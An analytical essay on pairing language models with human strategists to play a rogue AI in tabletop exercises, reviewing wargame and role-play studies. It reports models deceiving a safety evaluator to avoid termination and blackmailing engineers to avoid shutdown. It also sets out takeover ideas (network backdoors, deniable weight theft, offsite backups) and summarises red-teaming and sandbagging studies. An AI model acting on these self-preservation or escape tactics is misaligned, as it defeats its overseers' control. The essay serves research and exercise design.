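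Everyone in a tabletop exercise knows roughly when the session will end. A President who has tolerated the AI for four rounds may shut it down in the fifth because that is the final round. A model that forecasts from the earlier rounds could easily miss this, so its human partner should ask specifically what each player might do when there are no later rounds to consider.

Payne's models were also predicting other models. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the study in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026). They argue that games between models provide data about models but little about how people behave in a crisis. They do see a use for models as red-team assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. A hybrid red cell playing the AI would need a model that can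 predict its human opponents, an ability Payne did not test.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. This would be a serious weakness in a model playing the rogue AI, because an AI that could be switched off will often benefit from giving up something small and waiting.

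The rules of Payne's game at least partly explain the models' escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so conceding rarely helped. Panda and Reddie blame the models' training data, which contains far more writing about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the game's goals. In their nuclear crisis game, models found ways to avoid war until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write any move, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's setup mattered. Teams using a hybrid red cell may want to check whether the wording of the AI's goals accidentally rules out compromise.

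Payne also assigns the models personalities, calling Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman." These labels are a poor basis for choosing a team's model. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, each question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions about escalation. A single game can therefore make a model look bolder or more cautious than it usually is. This inconsistency is mildly useful to a strategist who wants alternatives, since asking again may produce a different recommendation.

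GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash date from December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so they are about a year and a year and a half older, respectively, than the models of late 2026. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the study didn't use the top-tier versions available at the time. Current models may well forecast better, but only new games would show whether they still misjudge opponents near a deadline.

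### Specialist knowledge

A strategist who understands governments and AI companies may know very little about computer security, biology or power grids. In cybersecurity, a current model may know more than almost any person likely to be on its team. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

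In a tabletop exercise, the strategist needs to know whether a plan is plausible, how long it would take and what might give it away, but not the technical details of the attack. Suppose the strategist wants the AI to gain access to a rival company's computers within one round, which represents three months. The model could assess whether three months is realistic and whether the rival's security staff would probably notice. The strategist could then declare a move that the facilitator can judge more easily.

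This help is most useful in the early rounds, before the scenario grants the AI superhuman hacking skills. After that, the strategist would still benefit from expert knowledge of subjects where the scenario gives the AI no special powers, such as how long a government takes to buy and install new equipment.

The institute's test measured whether models could carry out an attack, not whether they could advise a non-expert well in two sentences. The test also had a clear standard of success, whereas players in a tabletop exercise may not check a confident answer about electricity supply or treaty law. In the CIA and IQT Labs game, everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate," but only the experienced player had asked for sources.

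Whether a model's mistake matters depends on the game. The organizers of the April 2025 game saw a model's tendency to make things up as an advantage, because it could invent plausible details about fictional countries from very little background. But a rogue AI exercise is usually set in the real world a year or two from now, where an invented law or power station could lead all the players to the wrong conclusion about what an AI could do. Out-of-date knowledge causes a milder version of the same problem. Participants in the play-test asked Mistral 7B about current events, although its knowledge ended in 2022, and some became frustrated with the answers.

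The models in the institute's test are current, unlike those in the two games, and are far better at cybersecurity than the GPT-4o assistants. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level cybersecurity tasks before April 2025, the month of the CIA and IQT Labs game. A year later, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The institute also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have doubled about four times between the game and the institute's December result, a roughly sixteenfold increase.

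Language models may have improved much more slowly at political judgment than at breaking into networks. A developer can automatically check whether a model has broken into a test network and train it on the result, but has no comparable way to check a prediction about how a chief of staff will react to an offer. The strategist therefore has more reason to defer to a current model on whether the rogue AI could get into a network than on whom the AI should approach once inside.

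## Does the model stay in character as a misaligned AI?

A model can be good at strategy and still play the wrong character. Suppose the dice have produced the self-preserving AI that Adler had to play, and the government proposes to switch it off. One model drafts an ingenious, workable plan for an orderly shutdown in which no hospital loses service. A strategist who checks only whether the plan would work will miss the mistake, which is that only an aligned AI would want it. The same check will catch the mistake of a model that stays in character but threatens the President in the first round, because the threat gets the AI switched off sooner.

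Staying in character is a particular concern with language models because their developers train them to be helpful and harmless, and a misaligned AI may be neither. A model might refuse to draft a hostile move, write a milder one than the character would make, or drift toward cooperation as the game goes on. It might also play a stock villain from the many takeover stories in its training text.

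### Refusals and poor villains

A refusal is easy to notice. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers to questions on nuclear policy, and the model with the most invalid answers refused only five times. But those models only had to choose from a short list of options. Someone playing a rogue AI may want to plan a cyberattack or the theft of a pathogen, and developers build safeguards around such subjects. For example, the two OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network might decline to discuss a hacking move if their cyber safeguards were switched on. The strategist can write that move alone, without the technical details, so a refusal mostly just slows the team down.

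A softened or clumsy move is harder to spot, and the best evidence on it comes from a study of models playing fictional characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had language models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model read a character profile and a scene, then continued the scene in character. A second language model deducted points wherever the continuation did not fit the character's traits. A flawless continuation would score 5, plus a small bonus for length.

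| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop comes at the egoists, who, much like Adler's AI, put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.

Some low scores came from open aggression rather than excessive kindness. For a scene in which two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. In a tabletop exercise, an AI character that behaved like Claude's rulers would alarm the other players and probably be eliminated before the round ended.

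Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) also describes a trade-off between safety and the quality of role-play, particularly for villains. The rankings offer some support, because Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a general chatbot leaderboard but came 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, Yi and colleagues did not compare any model with a version without safety training, and some of their data fit the explanation badly. Loyal moral paragons drew an average penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists (3.42), even though safety training does little to discourage loyalty. No people attempted the task, so the scores don't show whether models play villains worse than the average tabletop player.

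Models have also played a misaligned AI without apparent reluctance. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, told four models that they were AI systems under safety evaluation and that insecure code had made them misaligned. Another model would decide whether to deploy or terminate them, and they could confess or deceive it. All four chose deception every time, and three always succeeded. They had less to do than the models in the villain study because the prompt named both options and listed the reward for each. Choosing a self-serving move may be much easier for a model than speaking as a self-serving character, in which case the human on a hybrid team should speak for the rogue AI.

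### Cooperative words, coercive moves

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that students at American universities had used in four crisis simulations. The models had to explain every choice, and about a third of their main justifications appealed to stability and de-escalation. Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning and suspect that models may be unable to represent actors who think mainly in terms of power.

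However, all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became more severe. In the prompt, each model was a think-tank analyst who decided for every government in the scenario, so none had to play a single hostile actor. The category for stability and de-escalation included deterrence and the balance of power, which a ruthless state would also cite.

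A model can escalate in polite language. In the Greenland crisis game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a prompt that primed the models for coercion raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States in one game, justified coercive actions by citing legal norms. A misaligned AI would probably talk this way too, because it has good reason to sound cooperative while it needs people's permission. To tell whether a model has drifted out of character, the strategist should ignore a draft's tone and check whether the plan would advance the AI's goals.

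### Borrowed plots

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, offers an explanation of why a model might play a familiar villain. It describes a language model as something like an author who has learned to write many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. When Claude Opus 4 had to complete a thought about a secret goal it must not reveal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal. The model apparently treated its character as an AI and gave it the kind of secret that AIs have in stories.

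Something similar may explain a better-known result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks the models learned this mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. A model playing a rogue AI may therefore readily suggest blackmail, and players who follow AI news will expect it.

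*Open Character Training* (2025) offers a useful standard for judging such drafts, describing many of the "evil" models in earlier research as closer to cartoon villains than to realistic malicious agents. One of them told a user with an unhappy marriage to hire a hitman. A model trained by a different method asked the user which parts of the marriage felt most suffocating, and whether there was any real reason to continue it. The comparison is anecdotal, but the second reply is much closer to how a patient misaligned AI might manipulate a President's chief of staff.

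### ChatGPT as Russia

The fullest test of a model playing an adversary is the Arctic wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf model, listed as ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The game's crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from its Northern Fleet.

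The game had five turns. In each, the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a NATO response by majority, and if they failed, individual countries could act alone. ChatGPT received the same scenario information and made a single national decision per turn. A gamemaster checked its decisions for obvious errors and impossibilities but did not rewrite them, so the decisions were almost entirely the model's own.

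The institute's staff had done a lot of thinking for the model in advance. Their prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime. It also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Some weights changed with events. For example, the Ministry of Defense's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

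The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed how plausible the play had been. They found it coherent across several domains. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT did all of the following in one turn:

- sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach;
- protested to the UN Security Council;
- banned exports of Arctic crude oil;
- released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression;
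- began deniable underwater operations to deter another attempt.

Throughout the game, the model kept its pressure short of open war. It combined legal claims, economic pressure and deniability, a mixture the reviewers recognized from Russia's real conduct.

They also thought ChatGPT was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, took an action that looked disproportionate or emotional, or used private contacts between heads of state. One expert called it logical and measured, which the Kremlin often isn't. It also lacked a clear long-term aim. For example, it proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment that had no apparent connection to Russia's ultimate goals. When it gave reasons for a move, it mostly described what the move accomplished, without explaining why it was better than the alternatives.

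Keelin Coltrane Wolfe, who wrote the George Mason University report, traces most of the faults to the prompt and only some to the model.

| Fault | Cause in the prompt | Cause in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Too rational and cautious | The escalation penalty rewarded caution, and nothing represented emotion or brinkmanship | Training on broad text leads to rationalized, consensus-style answers |
| No sign of Putin's personality | The prompt described institutions and gave no profile of the leader | None given |
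| Weak long-term purpose | Nobody set an explicit objective at the start | None given |
| Thin reasons for moves | The prompt asked for two or three sentences and no rejected alternatives | None given |
| Predictable, step-by-step pressure | Weights changed by too little to alter behavior | None given |
| Factual errors | Nothing required the model to verify details | Models can combine information into plausible falsehoods |

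The factual errors included offering favorable terms for exports of liquefied natural gas to Poland, which doesn't buy any from Russia. ChatGPT also based a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on a 1974 maritime safety convention, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one.

Wolfe's diagnoses are plausible, but the institute did not replay the game with a better prompt to check them. Blaming a prompt afterwards is also easy, because a critic can always name an instruction it lacked. The reviewers saw one game with one model, which was already old at the time, and had no human red team for comparison.

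The faults would matter differently in a game about a rogue AI. A superintelligence might well be methodical and unemotional, so the manner that made ChatGPT unconvincing as Putin could suit the role. A weak sense of purpose would harm the portrayal more. A dice roll can determine the AI's goal, such as self-preservation, but someone still has to turn that into an aim for the end of the game, such as having working copies outside the company's control. The reviewers could compare ChatGPT's play with decades of Russian behavior, but nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence, so anyone assessing role fidelity can only compare the AI's play with its written goals.

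### The model, the prompt or the game?

ChatGPT showed restraint in the Arctic exercise, whereas models in Payne's nuclear simulation used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The two exercises had different models, prompts and rules, so comparing their results alone cannot explain why some models play aggressively.

In League and Dawson's nuclear crisis game, the sides went to war only in the final version, when one side, Red, had the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms. In the first version, each side set its own agenda, and they avoided war despite some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again, without demonstrations, after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons.

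A few runs cannot confirm that the objective, rather than the model's disposition, caused the escalation. Repeating the same game a thousand times wouldn't confirm this either, because the model has the same biases in every run. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only whether the players are given goals and whether they pick moves from a menu.

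Red's aggression in the final version could also mean that it was staying in character. It had orders to get its way, so a Red that kept compromising might have been playing out of character. Restraint would be in character for an AI whose goals call for patience.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect of the rules more cleanly. It uses a simple game in which each player either attacks or does nothing in each period, and the first attack ends the game. Four models each played 20 games under every set of rules.

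| Rules | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are 10 periods | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

The same models played every version, so the differences between the rows must come mainly from the rules. The choice of model also matters, because the models differed greatly from one another under the same rules. A tabletop exercise combines features that have opposite effects: the players talk constantly, but there are many of them and they know roughly when the game will end.

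The nuclear benchmark that Jensen and colleagues released in August 2026 separates some other causes of escalation. In its 76 crisis scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that were a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models, and from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea across countries. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised that share by at most 8 percentage points for any model.

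The country's large effect on the answers may partly reflect good characterization. In a sample the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But each question stood alone, with no opponent to respond, and Jensen and colleagues did not vary the state's objectives, so the benchmark can't test League and Dawson's explanation.

The model, the prompt and the rules all seem to affect aggression, but no experiment has varied all three together. A team whose AI character seems too violent or too timid should check the character's written goals and the game's rules before trying a different model.

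### Role-play and disposition

A model that schemes well as a rogue AI is doing what its users asked. Its moves are evidence of what it can plan, but they don't show that it would scheme without being assigned the role. Playing the role badly doesn't show that a model is safe, either. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) made the basic argument about chatbots that seem to want to survive. On that view, no entity with its own agenda lies behind such talk: "There is just a dialogue agent role-playing such an entity."

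The prompt told the models they were misaligned and offered rewards for deception, so their constant deception of the safety evaluator is weaker evidence of a propensity to scheme than Pham suggests. In another game in the same study, a restaurant consultant could earn a commission by steering a tourist to the wrong restaurant. Without instructions to deceive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85% of trials when the tourist fully trusted it and both could see their past consultations, but GPT-4o rarely did. How often the same models deceived depended heavily on their role.

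*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined the internal activity of models playing historical figures such as Darwin. It used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from this activity whether a model represents a statement as true. With only a prompt, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of what was true changed little. Even after further training on in-character answers, the probes' scores for false beliefs from the character's era moved only 0.05 on a scale from false (0) to true (1).

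Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it harmful much more broadly. That training moved the probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. These results concern factual beliefs, and a model's goals might respond differently. The researchers also acknowledge that the probes may track something other than belief. Still, the results suggest that a prompt for a single game changes a model far less than training can.

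The blackmail tests are somewhat better evidence of a model's disposition, because they put models in a dilemma without casting them as villains. But a model might still have treated an obviously fictional situation as a story and written the dramatic next scene. Marks and colleagues' account makes disposition even harder to distinguish from role-play, because it treats the ordinary Assistant as a character too, though they are unsure how completely it explains what AI assistants do.

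Training can also transfer a character's traits to the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about people. In some, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted, and the Assistant picked up the same behavior. In stories that contrasted a helpful character with a dismissive one, the Assistant adopted only the helpful character's habits. A well-played rogue AI is often helpful and polite until the last round, so organizers have good reason to keep their game logs out of training data.

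## What does the human strategist contribute, and where does the human hold play back?

Reviewers of ChatGPT's play as Russia found no clear long-term aim and no private talks between leaders. A human strategist can bring both to a hybrid red cell, along with a feel for the other players and some knowledge of how institutions behave. But the strategist's habits can also make a rogue AI predictable or too human. Almost all the evidence comes from human-only play, and much of it from Intelligence Rising, which has no AI seat.

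### A long-term aim

A strategist can decide in the first round what the AI should have by the last one, then judge every draft by whether it serves that goal. People have played the AI this way. The player whose aligned AI kept declaring that it was sandbagging stuck to that policy even though it horrified the Western players. A participant in the "Optimal China" session described a slower scheme, in which an AI obeys its written specification while its advice leads people to rewrite that specification in its favor. Each piece of advice might look harmless, so a model that drafts one round at a time could easily miss the larger plan.

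People don't always plan ahead, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the government teams in Intelligence Rising as mostly reactive. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were already pursuing large-scale automation of jobs. Teams that acted strongly on AI safety early sometimes drifted to other goals later, and most players showed little awareness that early policies would limit their later choices. These are the impressions of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. A player in the AI seat at least starts with a goal set by the dice or the organizers, but has to keep returning to it.

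### Reading and bluffing the other players

Moorhouse, the Australian war-gaming practitioner, thinks reading the room still needs a person. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) gives the example of a player who goes quiet because their boss is sitting next to them. A transcript might show that the player has stopped talking, but it won't show why. Moorhouse is describing the facilitator's job, and the claim rests on professional experience rather than a test, but a strategist at the table can notice the same thing and approach that player alone during the next negotiation.

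In a 2024 session of Kokotajlo's exercise, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI. He recalls in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that his team tried to warn the President about misaligned AI, but the President's player was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond. An AI player who noticed this would have known that the White House was unlikely to interfere that round.

Mowshowitz also concluded that the other characters will hand decisions to the AIs as long as the AIs appear helpful and aligned, because each expects to lose to rivals who do so. If so, a player bluffing as the AI may mostly need to be useful. But dice rolls had given the AIs in that game something close to true morality, so their helpfulness was sincere. The session is therefore evidence of how readily players trust an AI, but it provides little evidence of how well a human player can deceive them.

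Intelligence Rising offers better evidence that people bluff. In most games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw teams act underhandedly in private while criticizing others' ethics in public. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. In a few games, teams agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research resources defected.

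The rules made deception easy by letting teams keep some actions secret. Language models also deceived one another in Payne's nuclear simulation, so willingness to lie isn't unique to humans. The human's advantage in a tabletop exercise is that they can bluff face to face, notice a doubtful look and change the story within seconds.

### Knowledge of institutions

Organizers often choose players for what they know. Sentient Futures, for example, assigned roles in its *AGIxAnimals Wargame* based on players' expertise. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included someone who was working in AI development or governance or training to do so. The facilitators think this made the play more realistic.

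A strategist with that background can tell which threats to take seriously. If a US team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalize an AI company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. A strategist who knows how slow such a takeover would be can have the AI encourage the lawsuit instead of fleeing the data center. In the Arctic game, the Latvian attaché was the one who noticed that ChatGPT had misread a maritime convention.

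But confidence is a poor guide to this kind of knowledge. Players in Intelligence Rising came mainly from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators could not tell whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

### Strategies nobody tried

In one ending of AI 2027, the company discovers that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee restricts it before it can react. A reader objected online that Agent-4 should have prepared for this, and suggested three ways:

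- hide a backdoor in the company's network, so that it could escape even after a shutdown;
- let a competitor steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in a way it could deny;
- influence the company's politics, for example by leaking the misdeeds of employees who favored caution.

Kokotajlo called this the best objection so far. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but said none had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He doubted they were low-risk, and thought the backdoor and the theft were more dangerous for the AI than the politics.

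Some players may therefore have considered a backdoor and sensibly rejected it. Kokotajlo also didn't say how many games he had in mind, and a reader at home has much longer to think than a player with half an hour. Still, the third suggestion is ordinary office politics, and surprisingly, nobody playing a scheming AI tried it. If asked, a model could have listed all three suggestions in seconds.

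Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a similar lack of invention in government teams, which struggled to come up with effective regulation. Players also often resisted a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to control the future. The facilitators say this may have been a realistic judgment about markets, but they also suspect that players find extreme outcomes hard to imagine, even when there is a historical precedent such as the East India Company. A strategist who resists extreme outcomes in the same way might reject a model's best draft as silly.

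Human players borrow plots too. In a 2024 chapter, Avin, one of the Intelligence Rising facilitators, notes that older tropes and stories guide what people imagine about the distant future of AI. Avin adds that individual experts tend to predict poorly, partly because each has biases and an incomplete view.

### Personal theories of takeover

Most people who volunteer to play a rogue AI already have an idea of how one would win. In Intelligence Rising, players with technical backgrounds often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasize governance or markets. A security engineer playing the AI might plan an escape through the network, and a former diplomat might play two governments against each other. Either plan could be good, but the players would explore only one of them.

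At the conference where the 2024 session took place, Mowshowitz argued with well-informed people who believed that humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. He found this absurd but did not change their minds. The disagreement matters because, in his account, the game's outcome depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion emerged. A commenter liked the idea of using dice to choose among plausible assumptions, which would at least keep players from setting the AI's abilities to fit their favorite theories.

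### How instructions steer the search

A strategist's theory also reaches the model, through the instructions the strategist writes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this influence in a related activity, AI red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the problem. The study reviewed 228 examples, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into categories.

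They then ran an experiment that changed only the instructions:

1. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from organizations including Anthropic and Meta.
2. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the most general version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added the manufacture of the poison ricin. This produced 45 versions.
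3. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks.
4. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. After the researchers excluded faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk described generally / in some detail / in most detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
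| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The most detailed instructions were least effective for autonomy and physical harm but most effective for psychological harm, where 22.7% of attacks succeeded. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker and as a target.

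The findings on examples and definitions are less certain. Each of the five original sets either had them or lacked them, so another difference between the sets could explain the result.

Feffer and colleagues used no human subjects, so applying their results to a person who reads a role description is a guess. The results are more relevant to the model in a hybrid red cell, which also works from instructions that a human wrote. But the experiment counted successful attacks, whereas a strategist wants varied plans that suit the character. Including examples in the instructions might make the model's drafts more usable but also make them all resemble the examples. A sensible precaution is to first ask the model how the AI could achieve its aim, without mentioning hacking or persuasion, and to ask for details only after seeing the range of answers.

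Feffer and colleagues also argue that an exercise cannot show that harms are absent if its instructions never covered them. The same caution applies to the strategies missing from Kokotajlo's wargames, since the briefing may have directed the players' attention elsewhere.

### Human motives and tired players

People find it hard to play another person. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players had difficulty switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A misaligned AI is a much stranger character, and a human player may give it pride, resentment or a fear of death without noticing.

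The American AI that refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted ran the labs behaved much like a worker on strike. That might have been a sound strategy for its goals, or the player might have borrowed a familiar human grievance. Self-preservation is similarly ambiguous. For Adler's AI, it could mean keeping every copy running, keeping one copy safe or ensuring that a successor shares its goals. At one point in the "Optimal China" session, just over half of the world's AIs were in one company's data centers and had essentially the same system prompt. Such an AI could lose thousands of copies without becoming much weaker. The strategist should decide what the AI is trying to preserve before asking a model for drafts.

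Long sessions make careful play harder. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a participant in The Endgame recalls that an AI Futures Project game took more than six hours and The Endgame took an hour and a half, and thought the two had taught about as much. No published account measures whether the AI's player gets worse during a long session. Any fatigue would come in the last rounds, when the AI character is supposed to be most intelligent.

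*AgentBnB* lists "role dilution" among the recurring weaknesses of cybersecurity exercises, meaning that participants who have to play several characters at once become less authentic and less engaged. Someone playing several AI factions could have the same problem. A model can take over some of the factions, but somebody who knows the subject has to check its work for answers that are too convenient because, as Moorhouse points out, AI output sounds right whether it is or not. The strategist must also be able to explain the red cell's moves to the other players, who may ask about them.

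### Several people playing one AI

Adding people to a red cell can address some of these limits without a model. In the role-playing game The Treacherous Turn, each player typically controls one specialization of the shared AI, according to the game's *Web Tool*. The players mark the plans they carry out in a common log, which becomes a rough history of the AI's actions. Dividing the AI among players spreads the work, and the log helps them keep track of a long scheme.

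The starter scenario, summarized in The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads*, also gives its game-playing AI the unusual goal of maximizing a score that depends on expressions of human happiness. The score rewards these expressions whether or not anyone is happy, so players who try to make people happy are following a human motive instead of the AI's goal. The AI specializes in physical, agentic and epistemic theory but has no digital theory, even though many of its obstacles are digital, so the team has to find ways around this weakness.

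That scenario is lighthearted and rewards outlandish plans. This is good practice for the imagination, but a scheme that works there might fail in a stricter exercise. Talking to teammates seems to help players come up with ideas. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found players more creative in person than online, often because team debate led to more inventive actions. But teams in that game usually had only two or three members, and the government teams still struggled to invent policies.

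Extra players also need time to agree, and they add few new ideas if they all think alike. Intelligence Rising recruited largely by word of mouth, and its players tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. A rogue AI team recruited the same way might include four people who all expect the AI to escape by hacking. An organizer who wants a wider range of plans should probably add a trade negotiator or a fraud investigator before another AI researcher.

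## Whose limits dominate?

A strong move has to get through four stages before it changes anything in the game: someone must think of it, choose it and carry it out, and the adjudicator must credit it. Take an invented example, again with an AI that puts its own preservation first. The AI recommends that its company keep a full backup of its systems at a data center abroad. This sounds like housekeeping, but it would leave a working copy of the AI where an American shutdown order could not easily reach it. The move can fail at any stage:

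1. Nobody thinks of it. The model drafts speeches and cyberattacks, and the strategist has no better idea.
2. Nobody chooses it. The model drafts it, but the strategist passes over it because it looks dull.
3. The strategist carries it out badly, for instance by pressing the company's player about backups until she becomes suspicious.
4. The adjudicator gives it no credit, ruling that the company now has a backup and nothing else has changed.

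Weakness at one stage can limit a team that is strong at the others. If the chances of success at the four stages are 90%, 30%, 80% and 50%, each given success at the stage before, the move takes effect about 11% of the time. A model that always thought of the move would raise that to only 12%, but a strategist who always recognized its value would raise it to 36%. These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why a better model would do little for a team whose main problem is its own judgment.

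### A formula for the selection step

The selection step is simple enough to describe mathematically. Assume that a language model drafts n moves independently and that their quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and spread s (the standard deviation). The strategist rates every draft and plays the one with the highest rating. The correlation between the ratings and true quality is r, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who is guessing. The expected quality of the chosen move is then:

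m + r·s·E(n)

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). On average, the highest of n ratings is E(n) standard deviations above the mean rating. But part of any high rating is error, so a draft rated one standard deviation above the mean is only r·s better than the average draft. The expected gain is therefore r·s·E(n). Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, derives the same result for AI judges that choose among chatbot answers.

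The values of E(n) come from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which lists the expected gap between the largest and smallest of n draws. Half that gap is E(n), because the bell curve is symmetric. With m = 0 and s = 1, the chosen move has the following expected quality:

| Drafts | E(n) | Weak judge (r = 0.3) | Good judge (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
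| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.01 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured r for a person choosing a rogue AI's moves, but they show that judgment can matter more than the number of drafts. A good judge with ten drafts does much better than a weak judge with 100, who would need roughly 30,000 to do as well. Reading even 100 short drafts would take about 25 minutes, most of a round.

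A strategist whose own idea is worth 1 on this scale does better on average by ignoring the model and playing that idea than by picking from 100 drafts with r = 0.3.

Landesberg tested how well the formula predicts real choices. The formula implies that a judge will capture a share r of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over random choice. Five language models each scored four answers to each of about 500 questions, and the highest-scoring answer was selected.

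| Judge | r among answers to the same question | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The prediction is close for all five. In the main test, with 5,000 questions and GPT-5 as the judge, r was 0.27, but the judge captured only 21% of the improvement. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same question tied about two-thirds of the time.

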